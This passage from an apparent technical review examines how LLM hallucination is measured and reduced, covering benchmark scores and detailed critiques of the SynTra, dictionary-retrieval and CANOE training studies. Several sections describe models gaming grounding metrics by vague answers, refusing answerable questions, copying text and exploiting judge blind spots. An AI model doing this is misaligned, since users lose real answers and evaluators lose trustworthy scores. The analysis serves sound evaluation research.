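An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use a similar table for questions without a context. Their rows separate the questions that the model answered correctly before training from those it got wrong. They combine precision and recall into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, once for answers and once for abstentions, and then take the harmonic mean of the results:

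$$F1_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{2\,F1_{\mathrm{ans}}\,F1_{\mathrm{abs}}}{F1_{\mathrm{ans}}+F1_{\mathrm{abs}}}.$$

In the invented example, 80 of the 105 answers are correct, so precision for answers is 76%. Recall for answers is 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score is 78% for answers and 63% for abstentions, and the combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is 70%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot make up for useless answers with excellent abstentions.

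In the same study, one kind of supervised fine-tuning gave a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights a respectable F1 score for abstention, 72%, on a set of questions people had asked Google. But the model's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 10.8%. The problem shows up in the combined score, 43.5%, but not in the abstention score alone.

### Lower scores without better grounding

The easiest way to lower a hallucination rate is to say less. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This reply is fully grounded but doesn't give the reasons. In FACTS Grounding, judges therefore check whether each response addresses the request, and evasive responses count as inaccurate. In the first version, this lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini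 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The filter is weak, however. The judges agreed with human labels on only 67% to 70% of 450 test responses, and giving every response the more common label would have achieved 67% agreement. The first version also disqualified a response only if all three judges rejected it, so many vague answers probably got through. A count of supported details is a useful second control, because it falls when a model becomes vague. Jones and colleagues, for example, counted both the entities that occurred in the context and those that did not.

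A model can also lower its fabrication rate by refusing to answer. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* lists each model's answer rate beside its hallucination rate, which shows when a model is declining to summarise difficult documents. For question answering, the equivalent check is the over-refusal rate, which measures how often a model refuses questions that the text does answer.

A model can score well on most of the automatic methods by copying, because a sentence lifted from the document matches its strings, contains only its entities and passes any support-checker. Si and colleagues saw models start copying in early experiments that rewarded only short correct answers. A copied sentence may still fail to answer the question. For example, "The work will take six weeks" doesn't tell a reader why the library is closing. A program can measure copying as the share of the output that consists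 of long word-for-word runs from the context. Tests that require the model to combine or rephrase several passages will show whether it can do more than quote.

When a judge model supplies the training reward, the trained model may also learn to make the kinds of errors that judge tends to miss. Scoring the final tests with a different judge catches some of these errors, but both judges may miss the same kinds, so people still have to read a sample of the answers.

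### Where current models stand

Cheng and colleagues published these scores in December 2025. The grounding column gives the share of responses that the judges considered both grounded and responsive to the request. The other column gives accuracy on factual questions answered without a document.

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
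| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Some newer models scored lower on grounding than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro was five points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was well ahead on questions answered from memory, and GPT-5.1 was almost 20 points behind GPT-5. Better recall of facts evidently does little to keep a model's answers faithful to a document. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

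The judges wrongly flagged many grounded responses in Cheng and colleagues' own test. At the error rates found there, a model that never fabricated would score only about 78%. GPT-5.2 is close to that maximum, so these scores do not mean that the best models fabricate in a quarter of their responses. At the same error rates, a model whose every response was ungrounded would still score about 42%, but o3 scored less than that. Either the judges disqualified many of o3's responses as evasive, or their error rates differ a great deal from one model to another. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages, but Google both runs the benchmark and makes several of the leading models.

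The change of judges also means that older scores can't be compared with newer ones. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, presumably with the earlier judges. Cheng and colleagues' figures on the same prompts are 14 and 15 points lower. The benchmark's documents are fairly short, averaging 2,500 tokens and reaching at most 32,000, so it doesn't cover the lengths at which Roig found the most fabrication.

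Since 2023, Vectara has used its own detector to rank models by how often they add unsupported content when they summarise a document. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, written for the company, Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge limitations in current detectors and introduce FaithJudge, a judge-based method. Vectara has since moved its ranking to a larger and harder set of documents, so its older and newer rates are not comparable. CodingFleet's blog post *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, which relays Vectara's May 2026 table, gives hallucination rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that thinking modes hallucinate two to three times as often. Zhang and colleagues' results for most Qwen models show a difference in the same direction.

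Vectara's rates look much better than the FACTS scores, but summarising is a narrower task than answering varied requests. The FACTS judges also raise many false alarms, whereas Vectara's detector missed many fabrications on RAGTruth++. If it missed the same share in these summaries, the 5.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini would correspond to a true rate of about 20%. Vectara also sells products meant to reduce hallucination, so it has a commercial interest in the subject of its ranking.

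## Training on a name-list task and testing on real documents

In 2023, Jones and colleagues trained two language models to pick names off a list. They then measured how often the models fabricated when answering search queries, summarising meetings and writing clinical notes. They called the method SynTra, short for "synthetic transfer", and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2024. (*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated method of generating training data for search models.) The experiment appears to be the first direct test of whether training on a retrieval task that provokes fabrication reduces fabrication on real documents.

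The two models, Orca and Vicuna 1.1, are versions of Meta's Llama. Because they are so old, the comparisons between ways of training them are more informative than their hallucination rates.

### Ten trained vectors or all the weights

Jones and colleagues instructed the models to use only the provided context. They put this instruction in the *system message*, the opening part of a chatbot's input, where the developer tells the model how to behave. The untrained models received the same message, so the measured benefit of SynTra excludes any improvement from the instruction alone.

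SynTra adds ten vectors to the end of the system message and trains only those. Jones and colleagues call them a *postfix*, but the method is prefix-tuning. Each vector has 5,120 numbers, as many as Llama uses to represent one token, so SynTra trains 51,200 numbers in total, about 0.0004% of the number of weights in the model. All ten vectors start as copies of the vector for a space. Li and Liang had trained a smaller set of numbers and expanded it into the full vectors, because this made training more stable. Jones and colleagues used larger models and were able to train the vectors directly.

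Jones and colleagues hoped the vectors would act like a high-level instruction, such as "keep to the text", that applies to any task. For comparison, they also trained all 13 billion weights of each model on the same data. Training all the weights can change far more of the model's behaviour, including in ways that only help with lists of names.

### The loss

Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

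$$L=\alpha L_{\text{names}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The two parts are

$$L_{\text{names}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x),\qquad L_{\text{ref}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

$\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The first part is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the name-list prompts $x$, each of which has one correct output $y^{*}$. The second part is the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over *reference data*, which are ordinary prompts $x'$ on which the model's behavior should stay the same.

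Suppose the model gives the correct list a probability of 0.2, and the divergence on the reference prompts is 0.3. With $\alpha=0.5$ and natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.95. Raising the probability to 0.9 would lower the loss to about 0.55 if the divergence rose to 1, but raise it to about 1.05 if the divergence rose to 2. So improving on the names lowers the loss only if it doesn't change the model's other behaviour too much. With $\alpha=1$ there is no such limit.

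The reference data consisted of 50,000 prompts made from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. Half of the prompts asked only for an answer. The other half also asked the model to explain its reasoning or think step by step, which made the outputs more varied. The loss compares the trained model's behaviour with the original model's, not with correct answers, so if the original fabricated on a SQuAD passage, the loss encourages the trained model to keep doing so. Jones and colleagues mention a version of this risk but say it caused no problem in practice.

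They tried two settings. One used 100,000 name-list prompts and no reference data. The other, with $\alpha=0.5$, used 50,000 name-list prompts and the 50,000 SQuAD prompts. Because adding the reference data also halved the number of name-list prompts, either change could explain a difference between the two settings.

The published description contains two errors that could mislead anyone reproducing the method. First, it defines a function that equals 1 when the context supports the output, then calls the function's average the hallucination rate. Minimising that average would teach a model to fabricate, but the actual training used the log-probability of the correct list, so the results are unaffected. Second, the main text gives $\alpha=0$ for training on names alone, but under the formula this value would ignore the names. An appendix gives the correct value, $\alpha=1$.

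### The documents and the judge

The trained models then faced three kinds of real document:

- MS MARCO contains queries that people typed into the search engine Bing. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 that need more than a short answer, each with ten retrieved passages.
- QMSum contains questions about meeting transcripts. The 852 prompts included only the relevant lines of each transcript, which kept the transcripts under 1,800 tokens.
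- ACI-Bench contains 207 conversations between a doctor and a patient. The model has to turn each one into a clinical note with four headings.

In all three, the context is supposed to contain everything the model needs, so the tests measure whether a model adds information that isn't there, not whether it abstains when the answer is missing.

GPT-4 judged each response against the context and the request. It identified any unsupported passages and scored the response from 0 to 10 for grounding. Any score below 10 counted as a hallucination, so a 9 counted the same as a 0.

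The measured hallucination rate depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. An earlier prompt from another study, which asked whether the context supported or contradicted the response, gave rates below 3%. Jones and colleagues found this far too low and wrote a new prompt that told GPT-4 to check each piece of information, especially names, dates and numbers. With the new prompt, the untrained models had rates of 12% to 50%. The new prompt is proprietary, so others cannot rerun the evaluation exactly, and the paper reports no comparison of GPT-4's verdicts with human labels.

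### Results

Both training methods reduced invented names on 1,000 new name lists, and training all the weights worked better. The results on real documents were quite different. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, with the margins of error that Jones and colleagues report.

| Model | What they trained | Training data | MS MARCO | QMSum | ACI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
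| Orca | Nothing | – | 12.2 ± 1.0 | 18.1 ± 1.3 | 47.0 ± 3.5 | 25.8 |
| Orca | All weights | Names | 23.7 ± 1.4 | 24.8 ± 1.5 | 45.4 ± 3.6 | 31.3 |
| Orca | All weights | Names and reference | 19.6 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.5 | 47.0 ± 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Orca | Ten vectors | Names | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 16.2 ± 1.3 | 44.8 ± 3.5 | 23.6 |
| Orca | Ten vectors | Names and reference | 10.5 ± 1.0 | 15.8 ± 1.3 | 28.6 ± 3.3 | 18.3 |
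| Vicuna | Nothing | – | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 31.4 ± 1.6 | 50.2 ± 3.5 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names | 51.3 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 1.7 | 66.3 ± 3.5 | 58.2 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference | 21.1 ± 1.3 | 29.4 ± 1.6 | 50.5 ± 3.5 | 33.7 |
| Vicuna | Ten vectors | Names | 26.2 ± 1.4 | 35.7 ± 1.6 | 83.1 ± 2.6 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna | Ten vectors | Names and reference | 24.6 ± 1.4 | 33.3 ± 1.6 | 42.3 ± 3.5 | 33.4 |

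Training ten vectors with reference data lowered Orca's average fabrication rate from 25.8% to 18.3%, while training all of its weights on the same data raised it to 31.5%. With reference data, both methods lowered Vicuna's average slightly, to 33.4% for the vectors and 33.7% for all weights. Without reference data, Vicuna got much worse. Training the vectors raised its rate on clinical notes from 50.2% to 83.1%, and training all the weights nearly doubled its rate on search queries.

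A model can learn to stop inventing names on a list while fabricating more on other tasks. Someone who tested only on the names task would have chosen to train all the weights, which was the harmful option for Orca.

### How much of the improvement could be chance

The margins in the table match one standard error, which measures how much a rate would vary if the researchers had drawn other prompts. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. For Orca with the trained vectors and reference data, the rate fell by 1.7 points on MS MARCO and 2.3 on QMSum, each only about 1.2 or 1.3 standard errors of the difference. When the prompts of both sets are pooled, the fall is two points, or about 1.7 standard errors. On ACI-Bench the rate fell by 18.4 points, nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

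These calculations treat the responses before and after training as independent samples. Both sets of responses were to the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt might have detected smaller effects, but Jones and colleagues report only the separate rates.

More than 80% of Orca's average improvement therefore comes from the clinical notes (ACI-Bench). The average gives the three sets equal weight, although ACI-Bench has only a tenth of the prompts. Over all 2,059 prompts, Orca's rate fell from about 18.1% to 14.5%, less than half the 7.5-point fall in the average. About 59 of the 207 clinical notes contained a fabrication after training, compared with about 97 before. The paper gives the improvement on these notes as 16 points in its text instead of 18.4, probably because it used the 16.2-point gap between the vectors trained with reference data and those trained without it.

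The evidence from Vicuna is weaker. With the trained vectors and reference data, its rate fell by 1.6 points on MS MARCO and rose by 1.9 on QMSum. These changes roughly cancel out, so the 2.5-point fall in the average comes from the clinical notes, where the rate fell by 7.9 points, or about 1.6 standard errors. Vicuna's only clear improvement was a 5.1-point fall on MS MARCO after training all the weights with reference data.

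SynTra can reduce hallucination for every task and model, as Jones and colleagues write, but only if one picks the best training method separately for each task. For Vicuna, that means training all the weights for the meeting questions and the ten vectors for the clinical notes. A developer who must choose one version in advance gets a model that is slightly worse, or no better, on one of the three tasks.

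The harm is better established than most of the benefits. When all of Orca's weights were trained with reference data, its fabrication rate rose by 7.4 points on MS MARCO and 9.9 on QMSum, both more than four standard errors. However, these standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts. The paper gives one result for each setting, so we can't tell how much the rates would vary if the training were repeated with the examples in a different random order.

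### Fewer inventions or fewer details

To check whether the models were simply writing less, Jones and colleagues used Microsoft's medical entity model to count how many of the drugs, symptoms, quantities and similar items in each clinical note appeared in the conversation and how many did not. The table shows these counts beside GPT-4's hallucination rates for the same notes.

| Model | What they trained | Training data | Items not in the conversation | Items in the conversation | GPT-4's rate |
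|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Nothing | – | 9.9 | 17.2 | 47.0% |
| Orca | Ten vectors | Names and reference | 8.0 | 16.9 | 28.6% |
| Orca | All weights | Names and reference | 6.3 | 15.1 | 47.0% |
| Orca | All weights | Names | 2.0 | 5.8 | 45.4% |
| Vicuna | Nothing | – | 9.4 | 17.6 | 50.2% |
| Vicuna | Ten vectors | Names and reference | 6.3 | 15.0 | 42.3% |
| Vicuna | Ten vectors | Names | 4.7 | 11.2 | 83.1% |
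| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference | 5.3 | 14.5 | 50.5% |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names | 1.4 | 0.2 | 66.3% |

For Orca with the trained vectors and reference data, the number of unsupported items fell by 19.2% and the number of supported ones by only 1.4%. GPT-4's rate fell as well. This is the best evidence in the study, because two very different measures agree and the notes kept nearly all their supported details. Vicuna lost 14.8% of its supported items, so part of its improvement may come from leaving things out. Its unsupported items fell by 32.3%. (The text of the paper gives 36.5%, a figure that belongs to other settings.)

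The two measures conflict in other rows. Training all of Orca's weights with reference data reduced unsupported items by more than a third, but the fabrication rate as judged by GPT-4 stayed at 47.0%. Vectors trained on names alone halved the unsupported items in Vicuna's notes, but GPT-4 found fabrications in 83.1% of the notes.

The measures conflict partly because they count different things. A note with one unsupported item counts the same as a note with ten under GPT-4's rule, so the number of items can fall a long way without changing the share of notes marked as faulty. The entity model misses inventions that contain no medical term or quantity, and it probably flags many correct statements. It found an average of nearly ten "unsupported" items in each of the untrained models' notes, while GPT-4 found a fault in only about half the notes. Many of those items are presumably rewordings,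 such as "hypertension" in the note for "high blood pressure" in the conversation.

Training all of Vicuna's weights on names alone cut the average number of supported items in its notes from 17.6 to 0.2, a loss of 99%. Orca lost 66% in the same setting. It would have ranked as the most successful setting if only unsupported items had been counted. Jones and colleagues think Vicuna adapted too closely to the names task, and they warn against ever training this way.

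Jones and colleagues also measured how much the models' answers overlapped with human-written reference answers. With the trained vectors and reference data, Orca's BLEU score on MS MARCO rose from 10.5 to 13.8, and its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words in common, rose from 25.3 to 29.7. Vicuna's scores rose less. On QMSum, neither model's scores changed much. Jones and colleagues take the gains on MS MARCO as further evidence that the models fabricated less.

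This evidence is weak. Training all of Orca's weights on names alone raised the BLEU score on MS MARCO to 13.9, more than the vectors with reference data did. But in the same setting, the hallucination rate as judged by GPT-4 nearly doubled. Either GPT-4's verdicts were wrong or, more likely, the BLEU score rose for reasons unrelated to grounding. For example, shorter answers can overlap more with short reference answers.

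Jones and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They used the settings chosen for Orca and left out the GPT-4 evaluation because of its cost. On the clinical notes, the smaller model's unsupported items fell by 21.2% and its supported ones by 6.2%, a pattern like Orca's. The larger model's unsupported items fell by 49.1%, but its supported ones fell by 38.1%, so its notes may contain fewer fabrications mainly because they contain much less information. Its overlap scores on QMSum also dropped. Overall, Orca clearly produced fewer fabrications while keeping nearly all the supported details, the smaller Llama 2 roughly did so, and the other two models did not.

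### Learning to avoid line breaks

One reason to add reference data is that a training task can contain misleading cues. On the names task, the correct output is always a single line of names separated by commas, so a model that starts a new line is making a mistake and may well be about to invent names. Training on the correct outputs discourages line breaks as well as invented names, although line breaks have nothing to do with fabrication. On a real document, a model that avoids line breaks might write "The items are:" and stop without listing them.

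Jones and colleagues measured how often each model's outputs contained a line break. The clinical notes should nearly always contain some because they need four headings. Untrained Orca used line breaks in 88.4% of its notes. Training all its weights on names alone reduced this to 16.9%, while training with reference data as well kept it at 77.8%. For Vicuna with the ten vectors, the share fell from 83.1% to 28.5% without reference data and to 57.0% with it. The reference outputs include line breaks, so the penalty for departing from them helps the model keep using line breaks.

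The models did learn an irrelevant cue, and the reference data partly corrected this. It is less certain that such cues explain the rise in fabrication. Jones and colleagues conjecture that they do, and line breaks are one example that was easy to measure. But line breaks cannot explain Orca's largest improvement. With the ten vectors, adding reference data lowered Orca's hallucination rate from 44.8% to 28.6%, while the share of its notes with line breaks barely changed, from 86.5% to 88.4%. Training all of Orca's weights with reference data brought back most of the line breaks, but the hallucination rates on MS MARCO and QMSum stayed well above those of the untrained model. If misleading cues were responsible, they must have been other ones that nobody measured.

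### Missing controls

The result for Orca's clinical notes shows that training on a task with no realistic text can reduce fabrication on real documents, but it doesn't show that this happened because models fabricate on the names task. Testing that would require training ten vectors in the same way on a task that models do badly without fabricating, then checking whether the clinical notes still improved. The word puzzles that Jones and colleagues discarded would have been suitable. If vectors trained on splicing sentences had worked just as well, the likely explanation would be that any exacting task makes a model follow its instructions more carefully. In the preprint, Jones and colleagues say they do not know which properties of a training task reduce hallucination. They suggest only that the causes of fabrication on the names task probably overlap with those on real tasks.

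The comparison between training the vectors and training all the weights wasn't quite fair either. When training the vectors, Jones and colleagues chose between two learning rates and among three numbers of vectors by measuring how often Orca hallucinated on a separate set of MS MARCO queries. When training all the weights, they copied the settings that Vicuna's developers had used for a different purpose. A lower learning rate or fewer examples might have prevented some of the harm. A method such as LoRA, which they list among the things to try next, might also have done better. The experiment therefore shows that this way of changing the model's weights failed on Orca, but not that changing the weights is the wrong approach.

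SynTra's settings were chosen on real search queries, so the method was not developed from name lists alone. This probably matters little for the main result, because the improvement came on clinical notes. But the settings were not tuned for Vicuna, which improved less. Jones and colleagues think separate tuning would have helped Vicuna. They also suggest that Orca, which hallucinated less to begin with, may have been better at using an improved instruction. Two models are too few to separate these explanations.

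The study's models were limited to 2,048 tokens, so its results also don't cover long documents, where current models fabricate most. The study did not test contexts that lack the answer.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of SynTra. Later studies of training for grounded answers have mostly used other tasks. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which does not cite SynTra, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training against ungrounded claims and tested the results on an unseen benchmark.

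In the most closely related study, *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) trained models to retrieve information from numbered lists of dictionaries, in which each entry pairs a key with a value, both numbers. Given 85 dictionaries, the model had to report the value paired with a key such as 2931 and the dictionary that contained it. They trained Mistral 7B on only 350 of these prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo already solved about 99% of them, so they trained it on 150 prompts of a harder version, in which each key is a group of several numbers in scrambled order and other keys share some of the same numbers.

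Xiong and colleagues then gave the models questions with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when that document came near the beginning or the end. Training on the dictionaries improved its accuracy by 10.5% when the document was tenth in the list, and made it more even across positions. Mistral 7B's bias towards documents near the beginning also shrank. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the dictionaries worked better than training on the same kind of document questions that the test used. This differs from what Jones and colleagues had expected, which was that real examples might generalise more broadly than synthetic ones, though at greater cost. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-3.5 Turbo itself wrote the full-sentence answers for the real examples.

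Xiong and colleagues also dealt with misleading cues by including an answer template in some prompts, with blanks for the value and the dictionary number. The model could then predict the wording from the prompt, so training concentrated on the numbers. Models trained with the template did better on the document questions and on a separate test of reasoning over long texts. Trained without it, GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse at that reasoning test when it had to work step by step. A template in the names task could similarly have specified that everything go on one line, so that the models had less to learn about format, but nobody appears to have tried this.

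The dictionary training did little harm to other abilities. After training with the template, Mistral's accuracy went from 53.42% to 53.44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 47.63% to 47.74% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. This contrasts with the damage to Orca and Vicuna, perhaps partly because the dictionary training used far fewer examples.

However, Xiong and colleagues measured whether the models found the right answer, not whether the context supported everything they wrote. A model that finds the right document more often has less occasion to make something up. But every document question had an answer in the context, so the tests do not show what the models would write if none of the 20 documents contained the answer.

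## Reinforcement learning on synthetic reading questions

The studies of name lists and dictionaries trained models on outputs that the researchers supplied. Si and colleagues instead let a model write its own answers and rewarded the right ones. Their method, CANOE, also replaces the lists with short prose passages, so the training task resembles an ordinary question about a document. A program can still check the answers. Si and colleagues released the work in May 2025, and the AAAI conference published it in March 2026.

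### From a stored fact to a reading question

The questions are based on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Si and colleagues collected 30,762 triples about 6,316 subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages. They used only 41 relations, such as spouse, capital and country of origin. For each sampled triple, GPT-4o then wrote a question and a passage of about 150 words that states the fact. The object of the triple is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

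For example, the triple (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan) gives the question "What is the country of origin of Super Mario?", the answer "Japan", and a passage that describes Super Mario and mentions Japan. To make a counterfactual item, Si and colleagues ask GPT-4o for another real entity similar to Japan. If it suggests South Korea, GPT-4o then writes a new passage from the false triple (Super Mario, country of origin, South Korea), which might begin "Super Mario is a video game character from South Korea". The question stays the same, but the correct answer is now "South Korea", so a model that answers from memory gets it wrong.

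The training set has 10,000 items of four kinds:

| Kind of context | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find a fact that the passage states |
| Multi-step | 2,000 | Combine two to four linked facts |
| Mixed | 1,000 | Find the relevant passage among up to three, in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Any of the above, with a false fact in the text |

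Si and colleagues call the mixed contexts "inconsistent", but unlike the inconsistent contexts in *FaithEval*, these combine passages written for different questions.

When GPT-4o writes a passage based on a false fact, it may include the true fact by mistake. The method in *Context-DPO* avoids this risk. Si and colleagues do not mention checking for it when they describe their data.

### Three rewards for one output

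The prompt asks the model for three labelled parts: its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words. The output can earn three points:

- The *accuracy reward* is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the correct one.
- The *proxy reward* is 1 if the long answer is enough to answer the question. To test this, the program replaces the passage with the long answer, asks the model the question again and checks the new short answer.
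- The *format reward* is 1 if all three parts are present and correctly labelled.

These are three invented outputs for the counterfactual Super Mario item:

| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "According to the passage, Super Mario comes from South Korea." | South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "Super Mario is a well-known video game character." | South Korea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
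| "Super Mario originated in Japan." | Japan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so GRPO gives the outputs advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. In the actual training, each group had seven outputs.

The second long answer fails the proxy test because it doesn't name a country, so the model would presumably default to Japan. The same answer would probably pass on the factual version of the item, where Japan is correct. The proxy reward therefore tests the long answer more strictly when the passage is false.

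At the end of training, Llama-3-8B received the format reward 99.4% of the time, the accuracy reward 70.3% and the proxy reward 66.1%. The questions were still hard enough for outputs in the same group to differ, which GRPO needs to learn.

### Results with Llama-3-8B

Si and colleagues tested the trained model on short questions and on longer writing. The short questions include the counterfactual part of *FaithEval*, ConFiQA, and FollowRAG, a collection of 2,800 questions with passages from a real search. The longer writing includes summaries of news articles from XSum. The XSum score is the share of summaries in which the support-checker MiniCheck finds no unsupported statement. The other columns show the share of correct answers, judged by exact match for ConFiQA and FollowRAG. The average covers these four scores and four others.

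| Model | ConFiQA | FaithEval | FollowRAG | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 49.2 | 52.0 | 31.1 | 64.2 | 47.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.1 | 43.0 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 50.9 |
| Context-DPO | 66.3 | 37.5 | 29.9 | 65.2 | 54.0 |
| SCOPE | 35.7 | 55.7 | 30.1 | 70.3 | 46.6 |
| CANOE | 73.5 | 74.6 | 40.9 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 31.5 | 47.5 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 58.8 |

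CANOE raised the average from 47.7 to 70.3, but much of that rise comes from one test and may partly reflect the form of the answers. On FiQA, the factual version of ConFiQA, exact matches rose from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of responses that contained the correct answer anywhere rose from 59.3% to 84.9%. The untrained model often gave the correct answer within a full sentence, which doesn't count as an exact match. Without FiQA, the average would have risen by about 16 points instead of 22.6. Scoring all the short questions by whether the response contains the answer also gives a rise of about 16 points, from 57.4 to 73.6.

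The XSum result is the most direct evidence about fabrication. The share of summaries with an unsupported statement fell from 35.8% to 25.6%, according to MiniCheck. With 1,000 articles, that is a difference of about five standard errors. GPT-4o also rated the summaries higher after training, at 85.8 against 70.9, but it was prompted to judge readability and coherence, not whether a summary covers the main points. Si and colleagues did not count supported details, so the model may have made fewer mistakes partly by writing less.

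The claim that the small model beats GPT-4o overall also needs care. GPT-4o did better on FollowRAG and all three tests of longer writing. CANOE won the other four tests, but three of them use counterfactual contexts, where a model loses points for giving the true answer. The training set was also built much like ConFiQA and FiQA, with the same 41 relations, so these two tests closely resemble the training task.

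For comparison, Si and colleagues trained the same Llama model with each of two earlier methods, Context-DPO and SCOPE. Context-DPO uses direct preference optimisation on pairs of short answers, one that follows the text and one that doesn't. In *Context-DPO*, the models trained this way did best on every test, but all the tests, including ConFiQA, used questions with altered facts. In Si and colleagues' comparison, Context-DPO raised the ConFiQA score by 17 points but lowered the *FaithEval* score by 14.5, even though both tests use counterfactual contexts. One difference is that the *FaithEval* questions are multiple-choice. The method may have taught the model to handle one kind of question rather than to follow a text in general.

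SCOPE, by Duong and colleagues (2025), generates preference pairs for a particular task without human labels. When Si and colleagues trained it on 10,000 XSum articles, the XSum score rose to 70.3%. CANOE reached 74.4% without training on any news summaries.

### The same questions with supervised fine-tuning

Si and colleagues also used their 10,000 items for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This raised the ConFiQA score by about 16 points, so the model did learn from the items. But its score on *FaithEval* fell from 52.0% to 43.0%, and exact matches on FollowRAG fell from 31.1% to 19.2%. The share of FollowRAG responses that contained the correct answer fell even further, from 44.8% to 21.0%, so format does not explain the drop. When every short question was scored by whether the response contained the correct answer, the fine-tuned model averaged 56.4, one point below the untrained model.

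Supervised fine-tuning did less harm to a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, lowering its FaithEval score from 56.1% to 50.3% and its FollowRAG score from 32.6% to 29.0%. CANOE raised them to 70.5% and 37.0%. The effect of supervised fine-tuning was in the same direction for both models, and it agrees with what Jones and colleagues saw when they trained all of Orca's weights on lists of names. In both studies, supervised training improved performance on the training task or closely related tasks but made answers to other questions worse.

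At test time, CANOE models reason first and then give a long and a short answer, while the other models get ordinary prompts. Si and colleagues report no scores for the untrained Llama with CANOE's prompt, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than from reinforcement learning.

Plain GRPO allows a fairer comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Si and colleagues ran it on the same items with a reward for short answers, but without the long answer or its proxy reward. On the five short tests, plain GRPO averaged 60.5%, compared with 43.2% for supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% for the untrained model. Plain GRPO used its own prompt, which may also explain part of the 17-point gap over supervised fine-tuning, but the gap is large for two methods that learned from the same questions and answers.

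### What happened without each part

Plain GRPO did well on short questions but badly on longer tasks. Its quality rating for longer writing was 23.5, compared with 79.7 for CANOE and 64.3 for the untrained model. The model had learned to copy a few words from the text whatever the instruction was. It summarised an article about a struggling comedy club as "Comedy clubs" and simplified a passage about the first Pokémon games to "Pocket Monsters Red and Green".

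Si and colleagues gave the plain GRPO model no faithfulness score, because a support-checker would count copied fragments such as "Comedy clubs" as supported. Measuring only exact matches and unsupported statements would have made the model look successful.

Requiring a long answer and rewarding it prevented the copying, but the ablation removed both at once. It therefore doesn't show whether the proxy reward was necessary or whether asking for full sentences would have been enough. Si and colleagues also tried a reward for length, in case the model started copying whole passages into the long answer, and found no significant difference.

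They then replaced each difficult kind of item with easier ones, keeping the total at 10,000.

| Training set | Short questions, exact match | Longer writing, faithfulness | Longer writing, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 67.7 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| No multi-step items | 63.7 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| No mixed items | 64.4 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| No counterfactual items | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| No training | 36.3 | 66.6 | 64.3 |

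Without any counterfactual items, the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement on the short questions. Removing them mattered more for longer writing, where the gain in faithfulness fell from eight points to about three. This fits the idea that false passages make the proxy reward stricter, since the model can't pass the test by remembering the answer. But removing the 1,000 mixed items reduced the gains almost as much as removing the 5,000 counterfactual ones, and the scores have no margins of error. The ablation therefore supports using a varied training set more clearly than it supports any one kind of item.

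### An invented detail can earn full marks

The proxy reward tests whether the long answer contains enough information, not whether everything in it is true to the text. In the notice about the branch library, the question was why the library is closing, and the correct short answer is "roof repairs". Consider two long answers:

- "The library is closing for roof repairs."
- "The library is closing for roof repairs, after a winter storm damaged the tiles."

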